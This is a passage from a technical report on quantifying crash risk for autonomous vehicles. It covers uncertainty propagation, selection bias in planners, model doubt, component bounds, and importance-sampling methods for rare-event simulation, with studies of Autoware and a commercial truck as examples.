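| Too narrow | Omits the sudden turn | About 1 in 2 million |

A planner with a risk limit of 0.5% waits in the first three cases but turns in the fourth, even though the true risk is still 4.3%.

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* describes a similar failure. It gives one planner forecasts from two networks of nearly the same design, Trajectron++ and HAICU. Only HAICU uses class probabilities for each road user as input. In one scene, the Trajectron++ forecast omits the possibility that a vehicle behind the car will turn right. The planner therefore avoids the wrong places and does not account for the risk.

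Widening the forecasts did not fix this. When *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* multiplied the predicted variances by factors from a quarter to five, the planner scored at most 0.58 out of 1 with Trajectron++, but reached 0.77 with HAICU. Extra spread around the wrong path adds little probability to the missing one. The nuPlan simulator doesn't supply class probabilities, so HAICU could not use its extra input in these tests, which makes the results weaker evidence for passing those probabilities on. A forecast that assumed constant speed also beat Trajectron++ on eight-second plans, by 0.72 to 0.55.

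### Passing on a best guess or a set of samples

The simplest way to connect two stages is to pass a single best guess from one to the next. The tracker reports one position, speed and class for each road user, and the forecaster treats these values as certain. The system can instead draw a state from the tracker's probability distribution, draw a future from the forecast for that state, and simulate the plan in that future. Each sample takes one draw per stage, so 1,000 samples need 1,000 draws from each stage, and the system doesn't have to simulate every combination of them.

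The law of total variance gives the amount of uncertainty that each stage adds. Suppose the car needs three seconds to clear the junction. An oncoming car is 45 m from the point where their paths cross and is approaching at an estimated 12 m/s. At that speed, it would still be 9 m short of the crossing point when the turning car has cleared it. Let G be this remaining gap, X the oncoming car's actual speed now, and F what its driver does next:

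Var(G) = Var(E[G | X]) + E[Var(E[G | X, F] | X)] + E[Var(G | X, F)]

The first term is the variation from not knowing the speed. The second is the variation that the other driver's behaviour adds once the speed is known. The third is the remaining variation, which here comes from the turning car's own timing.

| Stage | Standard deviation it adds | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State estimation (speed known to within 1.5 m/s) | 4.5 m | 20.25 m² | 61% |
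| Forecasting | 3 m | 9 m² | 27% |
| Control | 2 m | 4 m² | 12% |
| All three | 5.8 m | 33.25 m² | 100% |

If the tracker passes on only its best guess of the speed, the first term disappears and the calculated standard deviation falls to 3.6 m. Assuming bell-curve errors, the planner then calculates a 0.6% chance that the gap closes completely, instead of the correct 5.9%. The table also shows that a perfect speed measurement would reduce the standard deviation from 5.8 m to 3.6 m, while perfect control would reduce it only to 5.4 m. But the law divides up only the variation that the models contain, so a future that the forecaster omits adds nothing to any term.

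*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* compares its planner with an earlier one that samples pedestrians' movements but treats the robot's own position as known. In the most crowded corridor, the robot reached its goal in 78% of runs when the planner included uncertainty about the robot's position, compared with 50% for the earlier planner. The effect on collisions was less clear. In successful runs, the share of time steps in collision fell from 4.7% with the earlier planner to 4.2% with the new one in the most crowded corridor, but rose from 1.1% to 1.4% in the least crowded.

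The paper also scores the planner's collision probabilities, the final output of the chain, by their average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. In the most crowded corridor, with overconfident inputs from both earlier stages, the score was 1.04. Always predicting the average collision frequency of 4.8% would score about 0.19, so the planner's probabilities were worse forecasts than a fixed guess made without looking at the scene.

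Running a large forecasting network on 1,000 sampled states can take too long, so developers also use faster ways to connect perception to forecasting. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* lists three: passing the perception network's internal features straight to the forecaster, removing intermediate steps such as tracking, and giving the forecaster probabilities as inputs. End-to-end systems train all the stages together as one network, but that alone doesn't carry uncertainty from one stage to the next. *SUPER-AD* (2025) criticises earlier attempts to include uncertainty in planning for ignoring uncertainty in perception.

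Some uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If the car would drive the same way past a parked van and a parked lorry, it doesn't need to tell them apart. The method in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) samples plausible versions of the scene, calculates the planning cost in each, and estimates how much resolving the uncertainty would reduce that cost.

### The luckiest plan

Like a tree search, a planner that compares complete plans tends to pick one whose danger its samples happened to miss, even if every risk estimate is right on average. Suppose the planner has 20 candidate plans, each with a true collision risk of 1%, and tests each one on its own 100 independent samples. A given plan has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of showing no collisions. The chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is

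1 − (1 − 0.366)²⁰ ≈ 99.99%

On average, about seven plans have a clean record. The planner picks one of them and estimates its risk at zero.

If one of the 20 plans were ten times safer than the others, with a risk of 0.1%, the planner would usually fail to find it. That plan would probably show no collisions, but so would about seven of the others. If the planner chose at random among the plans with no collisions, it would pick the safest one only 12% of the time.

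Selection also invalidates the zero-failure bound. For a plan chosen in advance, 100 samples without a failure show with 95% confidence that the risk is below about 3%. But if all 20 plans have a true risk of 3%, there is a 62% chance that at least one has no failures in its 100 samples, so the bound is wrong 62% of the time instead of at most 5%. The planner can avoid this by testing the chosen plan on new samples. Otherwise, it needs a bound that holds for all 20 plans at once, which is 5.8% for 100 samples without a failure.

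Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect in decision analysis, where people choose between projects or investments by their estimated value. They showed that the chosen option should be expected to disappoint, even when the individual estimates are unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof, which works for collision risk as follows. Let c be the plan with the lowest estimated risk and s the plan that is truly safest. Then c's estimate is no higher than s's, and c's true risk is no lower than s's, so

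estimate(c) − truth(c) ≤ estimate(s) − truth(s)

The right-hand side averages zero because s is a fixed plan with an unbiased estimate. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or less, so on average the planner either underestimates the risk of its chosen plan or, at best, estimates it correctly.

The overestimate grows with the number of options. In Smith and Winkler's examples, which Ben-Haim reproduces, all the options are equally good and the estimates have independent bell-curve errors. The winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. Positive correlation between the errors reduces the effect, which is a reason to test every plan on the same futures. If all 20 plans collided in exactly the same futures, the chance that at least one would have a clean record would fall from 99.99% to 37%.

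Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation. If experience with similar plans is worth 300 samples with three collisions, then adding 100 collision-free samples gives an estimated risk of 3/400, or 0.75%, instead of zero. If the prior is correct, the estimates remain right on average even after selection. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior. A hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates it from the options themselves, and Smith and Winkler used this approach, according to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. Here, the 20 plans would produce about 20 collisions in 2,000 samples, which is good evidence that a typical plan has a risk of about 1%.

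Too few samples also caused errors in tests reported in *RAP* (2022), where a robot optimised its path against sampled pedestrian movements. The planner underestimated the collision risk and gave up safety to follow its intended path more closely. *RAP* addresses this by training the forecaster to produce dangerous movements more often, and across 500 test episodes the planner then chose safer paths even with few samples.

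### Errors that last from frame to frame

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of camera frames, and the car gets ten frames before it is too late to brake. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten frames is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But 1% of pedestrians might wear dark clothing that makes the detector miss them every time, while it misses everyone else in 9.1% of frames. The average miss rate is still 10% per frame, but the chance of missing a pedestrian in all ten frames is now 1%, which is 100 million times higher and would not fall with more frames.

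A test that scores frames separately gives the same 10% in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, engineers have to count the encounters in which the detector missed the pedestrian in every frame. The same problem arises between sensors, for example when fog affects both the camera and the lidar.

Assuming independence can make the risk look too high or too low, depending on which probabilities are multiplied. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2023) assumes that the collision probabilities at successive planning steps are independent. This overstates a trajectory's total risk when one danger lasts for several steps. Multiplying the chances of missing a pedestrian in each frame makes the risk look too low, because the calculation treats every frame as a new chance to correct the error.

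### Doubt about the model

Suppose a simulation of the whole system reports one failure in a billion miles. The engineers are 99% sure that this is right, but they see a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something important and that the true rate is one in 100,000 miles. The expected rate is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

The expected rate is about one failure in ten million miles, 100 times the reported rate, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the simulator is wrong. If the engineers made the simulated system ten times safer without reducing that 1% chance, the expected rate would fall by less than 1%.

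A claim that requires only 95% certainty can hide this. On these figures, the true rate has a 99% probability of being one in a billion, so the engineers could state that rate as an upper limit with more than 95% certainty, even though the expected number of failures would be 100 times higher than that limit implies.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general argument. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the risk estimate is sound. Then

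P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose the report puts that probability at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes failures in an argument's theory, model and calculation. In a driving simulation, the theory might be that past traffic is a good guide to future traffic. The model would be the simulated sensors and pedestrians, and the calculation would be the code. The paper's example of a model failure is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had neglected the contribution of lithium-7.

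Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper on the optimiser's curse understated the expected disappointment in an example with three options whose true values were one standard deviation apart. The paper gave it as 0.22 standard deviations. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised it to 0.54, after a consultant alerted Smith and Winkler to an error in their simulation model.

The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. Ord and colleagues discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider that used about 30 steps to put one catastrophic risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the reported risk.

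When the reported risk is close to zero, nearly any other value the true risk could take is higher. The true risk could be lower, but only slightly, because risk can't be negative.

It is harder to say where the 1% comes from. Ord and colleagues concede that both the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw are very difficult to estimate, and the answer depends heavily on them. A 0.1% chance that the true rate is one failure in a million miles would only double the reported rate, while a 10% chance that it is one in 10,000 would multiply it by 10,000. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* with decisions about AI, argues that risk management must often rely on imprecise and contested expert judgements because the choice cannot wait. This is a reasonable defence of using a rough figure to decide what to investigate,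 but a regulator asked to accept a safety claim would still have no way to check the 1%.

Evidence from outside the simulator can reduce some of the doubt. If the car drove a million representative miles on real roads without a failure, the probability that the true rate is one in 100,000 would fall from 1% to less than one in a million, and the expected rate would return almost to the reported one. But if the engineers were instead worried about a 1% chance that the true rate is one in ten million, those miles would barely change that probability, and the expected rate would stay at nearly twice the reported one. Ord and colleagues also recommend independent models and arguments that reach the same conclusion, though two simulators built from the same traffic recordings would not be fully independent.

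### Worst-case bounds on components

Engineers can test a car's perception and decision-making systems separately, but they need a way to combine the results. In *Statistical Model Checking Applied on Perception and Decision-making Systems for Autonomous Driving*, Quilbeuf, Barbier and colleagues applied one simulation-based method to a perception system and a decision-making system at road intersections, and left connecting the two to future work. With their method, about 18,400 simulations are enough to keep the sampling error of each estimated probability within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Separate estimates for the two systems don't give a failure rate for the whole car, because they don't show how the decision-making system responds to the perception system's actual mistakes.

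*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) proposes combining component results through worst-case bounds. Its example is a car that drives along a straight road at constant speed and must stop for stationary objects. The car's perception system estimates the distance to the nearest object in every frame, and the car brakes as soon as an estimate falls below a threshold. It hits the object only if every estimate stays above the threshold until it is too late to stop.

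The errors in successive frames may be related in any way, so Vaicenavicius and colleagues don't multiply their probabilities. They use the fact that the chance of all the estimates failing cannot be higher than the chance of any particular one failing:

P(all k estimates fail) ≤ the smallest of the k individual failure probabilities

Suppose road data shows that there is less than one object per 100 km, and detection tests show that the failure probability in one chosen frame is below 0.001. Then

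collisions per km < 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or less than one per 100,000 km. If each of the two bounds has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, both are right with at least 90% confidence, even if their errors are related.

It would take about 2.3 million km of driving without a collision to show, at 90% confidence, that a system meets a stricter limit of one collision per million kilometres. Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate that about 16,000 detection tests and 26,500 km of road data would instead give each part an 80% chance of passing, if the true object frequency and failure probability are half their limits. If the two datasets are independent, the chance that both parts pass is about 64%.

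These savings come with a pessimistic bound. If the car gets five estimates, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is one in a million billion, but the bound remains one in 1,000. A car that is safe enough may therefore fail to pass. To show that a car is unsafe, Vaicenavicius and colleagues instead assume that the errors are independent, which gives a lower limit on the collision rate. The method cannot show whether the car is safe in the wide range between the two limits.

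Selection bias can also arise here if engineers estimate the failure probability for every frame and then use the lowest estimate, which may be low only by chance. Vaicenavicius and colleagues recommend choosing the frame in advance, or using the average over randomly chosen frames, which can't be lower than the minimum.

They present the example as an illustration and acknowledge that real systems are much more complicated. Their model treats needless braking as harmless, but on a real road it can cause a rear-end crash. They also warn that for systems whose workings engineers can't inspect, rare combinations of conditions may make brute-force testing the only option.

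The multiplication also requires the detection tests to contain the same mix of objects as the road. Suppose 2% of real obstacles are black tyre fragments, and the detector never detects half of them. Tests without tyre fragments would not count these failures. The true failure probability would be at least 1%, ten times the stated limit, and the car could hit ten times as many objects as the bound allows.

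## Estimating rare crashes in simulation

Simulating the whole car avoids having to combine results for separate components, but rare crashes take many runs to estimate. If a crash occurs in one scenario in ten million, crude Monte Carlo needs about a billion runs to estimate its probability to within 10%. Engineers therefore sample dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and correct the estimate for this afterwards. This works only if the sampling reaches every kind of crash that matters.

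### Importance sampling and its weights

Let x stand for everything random in one simulated scenario, such as starting positions, other drivers' decisions and sensor noise. The operational profile gives x a probability density p(x), and F(x) is 1 if the run ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

μ = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx

Multiplying and dividing by another density q(x), which produces dangerous scenarios more often, leaves this unchanged:

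μ = ∫ F(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The right-hand side is the average of F(x) p(x)/q(x) over scenarios drawn from q. The importance sampling estimate from n runs is therefore

estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ), with weights w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

It is right on average as long as q gives some probability to every failure that p allows.

Suppose x is drawn from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the system fails when x is above 5. The failure probability is 0.00000029, and a crude estimate with a 10% relative standard error takes about 350 million runs. If the engineers instead draw x from the same curve shifted to a mean of 5, half the runs fail. Each failure is then counted with a weight of exp(12.5 − 5x), which is 3.7 in a million at x = 5 and smaller for larger x. This method reaches the same accuracy with about 570 runs.

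The ideal q would produce only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal μ, and a single run would give the exact answer. Constructing this q requires knowing μ, so practical methods are designed only to approximate it.

Even when q produces many failures, it may make some common and others extremely unlikely. The unlikely ones then get enormous weights, and the estimate can be worse than one from crude Monte Carlo. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) explains that analysts traditionally avoid this by studying the system mathematically. Driving software is too complicated for that, so engineers treat it as a black box. They know the distribution of the inputs and can change it, but they learn how the system responds only by running it.

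### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method searches for a good q in several rounds. It needs a safety score for each run, such as the shortest time-to-collision (how long until two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed or direction). It also needs a family of distributions with adjustable settings, such as bell curves with different means. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw scenarios from the current distribution and run them.
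2. Keep the most dangerous few per cent, or all the failures once there are enough of them.
3. Weight each scenario kept by its natural density divided by its current density.
4. Choose the settings that best fit the weighted scenarios, and start the next round with them.

In the example with a threshold of 5, if each round keeps the highest 10%, the mean moves from 0 to 1.8, 3.3, 4.8 and finally 5.2. The engineers then draw fresh scenarios from the final distribution and calculate the weighted estimate.

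*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied this to six simulated vehicles on two kilometres of Californian motorway. The random inputs were the starting positions, headings and speeds, plus 404 numbers inside the neural network that drove the other vehicles. The method learned to box in the tested car with other vehicles and to make those behind it about 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as crude Monte Carlo with the same number of runs.

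A dangerous event here meant a time-to-collision of a fraction of a second, which is more common than a crash. A 20-fold reduction would still leave 50 million of the billion runs in the opening example. Later methods were designed to reduce the number of runs further.

O'Kelly and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations with each method for a car that steers by camera. The cross-entropy estimate was 33% to 56% lower than the crude Monte Carlo estimate at all four danger thresholds in their table. This may be chance, because only one of the differences exceeds two standard errors and the four thresholds share the same runs. But the cross-entropy estimates would also be lower if the sampler missed some kinds of danger. Its smaller reported errors cannot rule this out, because they are calculated only from the dangers it found.

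### Splitting and bridge sampling

Adaptive multilevel splitting replaces one tiny probability with a product of larger ones. It starts with natural scenarios and sets a cut-off that keeps the most dangerous 10%. It copies these until the population is back to full size, then makes small random changes to each copy. It accepts a change only if the new scenario is at least as dangerous as the cut-off, and it favours changes that make the scenario more natural. Then it raises the cut-off and repeats.

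For a standard bell curve, the cut-offs are 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. Of the scenarios above 4.75, 28.7% are also above 5, so the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.287, or 0.00000029. The scenarios themselves represent the distribution at each level, much as particles do in a particle filter, so the method doesn't need a family of distributions.

Splitting also shares a weakness with particle filters, because every scenario in the last round descends from a survivor of the first. If the car detects a pedestrian late, the runs range from comfortable stops through near misses to collisions, so splitting can approach the collisions step by step. But if the detector either detects the pedestrian or misses them completely, there may be no near misses between the safe runs and the collisions, and splitting may not reach the collisions.

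Bridge sampling makes the transition smoother. In the version that Sinha, O’Kelly and colleagues (2020), describe in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, stage k multiplies the natural density of each scenario by

exp(−βₖ × max(f(x) − γ, 0))

Here f(x) is the safety score and γ is the score at which a run counts as a failure. The factor is 1 for failures and smaller for safe runs. With β = 2 and a score in seconds, a run one second above γ keeps 14% of its density, and a run three seconds above keeps 0.25%. The method starts at β = 0, which corresponds to natural traffic, and raises β from stage to stage.

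If Zₖ is the integral of the density at stage k, then

μ = (Z₁/Z₀) × (Z₂/Z₁) × … × (Z_K/Z_{K−1}) × share of the final samples that fail

Each ratio comes from the samples of two neighbouring stages. Writing ρₖ for the density at stage k,

Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ = average of √(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁) over stage k − 1, divided by average of √(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ) over stage k

This is accurate only if neighbouring stages overlap. To improve the overlap, Sinha and colleagues train a neural network that reshapes each distribution into roughly a bell curve. They also move samples towards danger using gradients, which show how a small change in each input would change the safety score. If the simulator can't calculate these gradients, engineers have to approximate them with a simpler model.

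The number of stages grows with the logarithm of 1/μ. If each stage reduces the probability about tenfold, a failure probability of one in a million takes about six stages. Sinha and colleagues prove that the squared relative error is then on average at most 2KD/N, where K is the number of stages, N is the number of samples per stage, and D is at least 1 and grows as the overlap gets worse. With six stages and D = 5, N = 6,000 gives a relative error of about 10%. However, the proof assumes that N is large and that the samples have moved around enough to represent each stage, so it doesn't apply if they are stuck in one dangerous region.

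All three methods need the natural density of the inputs and a safety score. They differ in what else they need:

| Method | What else it needs | How it can miss a kind of crash |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A family of distributions to choose from | No member of the family covers every dangerous region |
| Multilevel splitting | A way to change a scenario slightly and run it again | None of its scenarios survive the early rounds |
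| Bridge sampling | Gradients of the safety score | The samples do not move from one dangerous region to another |

### The Michigan test of Autoware

Researchers at the University of Michigan used importance sampling to estimate a crash rate for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system meant to operate without a driver ready to take over. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, explain how they make the surrounding traffic more dangerous without distorting the result. They begin with simulated drivers who occasionally overlook a neighbouring vehicle, and they adjust how often this happens to match real crash statistics. At each time step, the simulator then does the following:

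1. For each manoeuvre that a nearby vehicle might make, multiply its natural probability by the probability that it would cause a crash with the tested car.
2. Add up these products for each vehicle, and select the vehicle with the highest total.
3. Make that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely, and let all the others drive naturally.
4. Multiply the weight of the run by the natural probability of the chosen manoeuvre divided by the probability used in the test.

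Suppose one vehicle has a 0.1% chance of cutting in, which would cause a crash half the time, and another has a 0.01% chance of running a red light, which would cause a crash 90% of the time. Their crash probabilities are 0.05% and 0.009%, so the simulator selects the first vehicle. If it raises the chance of cutting in to 10% and the vehicle cuts in and causes a crash, that crash is given a weight of 0.1%/10%, or 0.01. If the vehicle doesn't cut in, the run's weight is multiplied by 99.9%/90%, or 1.11.

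Changing only one vehicle at a time limits how much the weights vary between runs. If the simulator doubled the probability of 20 separate events and all of them occurred in one run, that run's weight would be 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, while runs without those events could have much larger weights.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware over about 3,500 laps of a simulated town with traffic lights and roundabouts. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate they give for human drivers (3 per million miles). The simulator gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so the estimate covers its decisions but not its perception. The estimate also includes collisions at speed differences below 5 mph.

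The gap is too large for sampling error or small differences in counting to change the conclusion about this version of Autoware. But the test is weaker evidence that the method works for a good driver. At three crashes per 1,000 miles, even crude Monte Carlo would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 simulated miles. At the human rate, it would need about 33 million miles, and the estimate would depend much more on how well the manoeuvres to amplify were chosen.

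The simulator makes that choice using a model of a human driver instead of the tested car. If the software fails in a situation that a human would handle easily, the simulator may not make that situation more frequent. A type of crash left at its natural frequency must happen at least once in about 1,200 laps, on average, to have a 95% chance of appearing in 3,500 laps. This hardly matters for a car that crashes every few hundred miles, but the simulator could miss most of the crashes of a car as safe as a human driver.

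### Competencies and their limits

The Michigan team also tested 14 separate skills, and Autoware passed six. Each test case ran three times, and a single collision in any run meant failing the skill. These are five of the results:

| Skill | Test cases | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to a vehicle that cuts in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Responding to a person at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
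| Unprotected left turn | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Responding to a vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% | Fail |
| Responding to a person crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail |

The percentages are not crash rates, because the team chose cases across difficulty levels, with more at the harder levels, and did not weight the results by how often each case occurs on the road.

A pass is also less certain than it looks, because Liu and colleagues base their confidence level on the assumption that a car that handles one case will handle similar ones. In their cut-in example, they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. Without that assumption, 36 randomly chosen cases without a collision would show with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below 8%. In a test-track trial, a Tesla passed all ten of its cases. By the same calculation, that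 would show only that the failure probability is below 26%.

The laps revealed problems that a fixed list of cases could easily miss. In one roundabout, Autoware got stuck after replanning its path because another vehicle had slightly encroached on its lane. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, and the developers fixed it after the team reported it. Autoware also stopped in a junction to yield to a car facing a red light, because its forecaster did not account for traffic lights.

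### Finding failures without estimating their rate

A search can find failures without showing how often they occur. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulated motorway scenario where another vehicle cuts in. They added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 crude Monte Carlo runs. With the same kind of errors, a simple driver model often used in research crashed 40% of the time.

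They then tried two methods that search for harmful errors. The first, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to train a program, by trial and reward, to choose the position error at each moment. The program gets a higher reward for more likely errors and a penalty if the run ends without a collision. The penalty grows with how far the truck stayed from the other vehicle. The second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of the error sequences it has produced so far.

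After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, but the collisions tended to follow one pattern. The diffusion method caused nine collisions in as many runs, but its error sequences were more varied and much more probable under the assumed noise. In four of the nine, the truck could not have avoided the collision even by braking as hard as possible. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

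Neither 94.6% nor 3% is an estimate of the truck's crash rate in such scenarios under the assumed noise, because neither method weights its runs to undo the distortion. The paper uses "importance sampling" more broadly, for any search that concentrates on failures. The 2,000 crude runs give a weak upper bound of 0.15% on the crash rate, with 95% confidence.

That noise is specified rather than measured. Warner and colleagues argue that a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This may not hold for lasting errors, such as those from a misaligned sensor, because the noise model treats errors at successive moments as independent.

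Failure searches still help developers, who can fix a fault without knowing how often it occurs. Warner and colleagues, for example, grouped the errors from adaptive stress testing into three patterns and found that errors in distance along the road mattered more than sideways errors. To estimate a failure rate from a search like this, developers would have to calculate a weight for every run and make sure the search could reach every important kind of failure.

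### The failure region nobody sampled

Suppose x measures how far an oncoming car's speed is above or below the software's prediction, in standard deviations. If x is above 5, the oncoming car arrives too soon and hits the turning car. If x is below −4, the software wrongly classifies the slow car as giving way and turns in front of it, causing a collision. The engineers know only about the collisions with fast cars, so they draw their scenarios from a bell curve centered at 5.

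| | From 10,000 runs around 5 | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | About 0.00000029 | 0.000032 |
| Relative standard error | About 2.4% | About 7.7 billion % |

The estimate is about 110 times too low, but the results show no sign of the error. The runs produce thousands of failures, and the weights vary no more than they should.

The weighted estimate is still right on average. A draw around 5 falls below −4 about once in 10¹⁹ runs, and when it does, its weight is at least 130 trillion. Averaged over enough repetitions, the rare, extremely high estimates would exactly offset the low ones, but in practice the engineers will see only low ones.

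Arief and colleagues prove a general version of this. Failure occurs when x is above γ or below −kγ, for any k between 0 and 3, and the samples come from a bell curve centered on γ. They show that the true relative error grows exponentially as γ increases. But with a realistic number of runs, the estimate settles near the probability that x is above γ, leaving out the failures below −kγ, and the observed relative error is very likely to stay moderate. In the example, γ is 5 and k is 0.8. If k were above 1, the missed failures would be the less common kind, so the underestimate would be smaller.

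In theory, the remedy is to find the most likely failure in each dangerous region, which Arief and colleagues call a dominating point, and sample around each of these points. With bell-curve inputs and some technical conditions, the number of runs then depends on the logarithm of 1/μ instead of 1/μ. But missing a dominating point can lead to the false confidence shown in the table.

Automatic search methods can also miss dangerous regions. Arief and colleagues tested a two-dimensional problem with two such regions and an extremely small failure probability. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one region. Its estimate was about 50% too low, even though its reported relative error was below 5% in most tests. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well when it could use two bell curves, but with a real car nobody knows in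 advance how many regions there are.

Crude Monte Carlo is a useful check when the missed failures are fairly common. In the example, 100,000 natural runs would have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure below −4. If the missed failures happened once in 100 million runs, a 96% chance of seeing one would require more than 300 million runs. Importance sampling was supposed to avoid the need for that many.

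### An upper bound from an outer approximation

Arief and colleagues propose deliberately overestimating the probability of failure. Their method, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, has two stages. In the first, engineers simulate a limited number of scenarios and train a neural network to separate the safe ones from the failures. They then enlarge the region that the network labels dangerous until it includes every scenario that the simulations have not shown to be safe. This enlarged region, called an outer approximation, contains all the real failures and some safe scenarios.

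In the second stage, an optimisation program finds all the dominating points of the enlarged region, and importance sampling around them estimates the region's probability. The program can find them all because the network divides the space with flat boundaries, which the program can search completely. This stage needs no more simulation because the network classifies each new sample as inside or outside the region. If the region contains every failure, its probability is an upper bound on the failure probability.

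The method infers that untested scenarios are safe by assuming orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a scenario causes a failure, so does any scenario that is at least as extreme in every respect. Suppose a car stops safely when the vehicle ahead brakes at 5 m/s² and its sensors have a 0.3-second delay. Under this assumption, it also stops safely when the braking is gentler and the delay is shorter. Each safe run therefore rules out failure in a rectangle of milder scenarios.

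This changes the result when the engineers miss a region. Suppose the same reasoning applies in both directions from zero, and they have tested speeds up to 4.9 standard deviations above normal but none below. The method would count every slower car as dangerous and give an upper bound of about 50%. That is useless for a safety claim, but it isn't falsely reassuring, and it shows that the tests are incomplete. If they added safe runs down to 3.9 standard deviations below normal, the bound would fall to about 0.00005, compared with the true value of 0.000032.

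Arief and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car that follows a human-driven vehicle for a minute, with the human's driving represented by 15 random accelerations. The enlarged region had 42 dominating points, against 5,644 for a simpler version that used the rectangles without a neural network. They calculate that about 1,000 runs would estimate the bound with a relative error of about 1% and check whether the crash probability is below one in 100 million. That would take about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for crude Monte Carlo. The bound itself may differ from the true crash probability by more than 1%.

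The monotonicity assumption is plausible when one car follows another in a lane, although Arief and colleagues say only that their example is close to satisfying it. It is doubtful at a junction. A turning car waits if an oncoming car is 20 m away, and has plenty of time to turn if the oncoming car is 100 m away. The danger may be at 45 m, where the software calculates that the gap is just big enough. A safe run with the oncoming car closer therefore doesn't prove that a run with it farther away is safe. Autoware's problem in the roundabout, which appeared only in one arrangement of vehicles, is the same kind of exception.

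When the assumption fails, the calculated probability may not be an upper bound. Arief and colleagues suggest that engineers might learn a different description of the scenarios in which the assumption holds, but leave this to future work.

### Bounds for a finite number of runs

Another approach reserves part of the sampling for natural scenarios. A defensive mixture draws a fraction α of the scenarios from the dangerous distribution and the rest from the natural one. No weight can then be larger than

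W = 1/(1 − α)

If 90% of the runs come from the dangerous distribution, W is 10. In the example with failures above 5 and below −4, a million runs would include about 100,000 natural ones, which would probably contain about three of the missed failures.

A limit on the weights also makes a confidence bound possible. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one that holds for any number of runs N greater than one. With probability at least 1 − β,

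μ ≤ estimate + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where V is the variance of the weighted results in the sample. The bound does not require monotonicity or a complete list of dangerous regions. If the dangerous distribution misses a region, the bound is still valid but becomes looser.

This bound can be very loose when failures are rare. In the example, suppose a million runs with α = 0.9 include three failures below −4. The 95% bound is then about 0.00016, five times the true value. Crude sampling would have done better because the dangerous distribution concentrated on the wrong region. A million crude runs would typically contain 32 failures and give a bound of about 0.000043.

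The last term, about 8.6W/N at 95% confidence, remains even when the dangerous distribution is well chosen. Using this bound to show that the failure probability is below one in a million takes at least 86 million runs with α = 0.9, or 10 million with α = 0.15. Crude Monte Carlo takes three million with the zero-failure bound.

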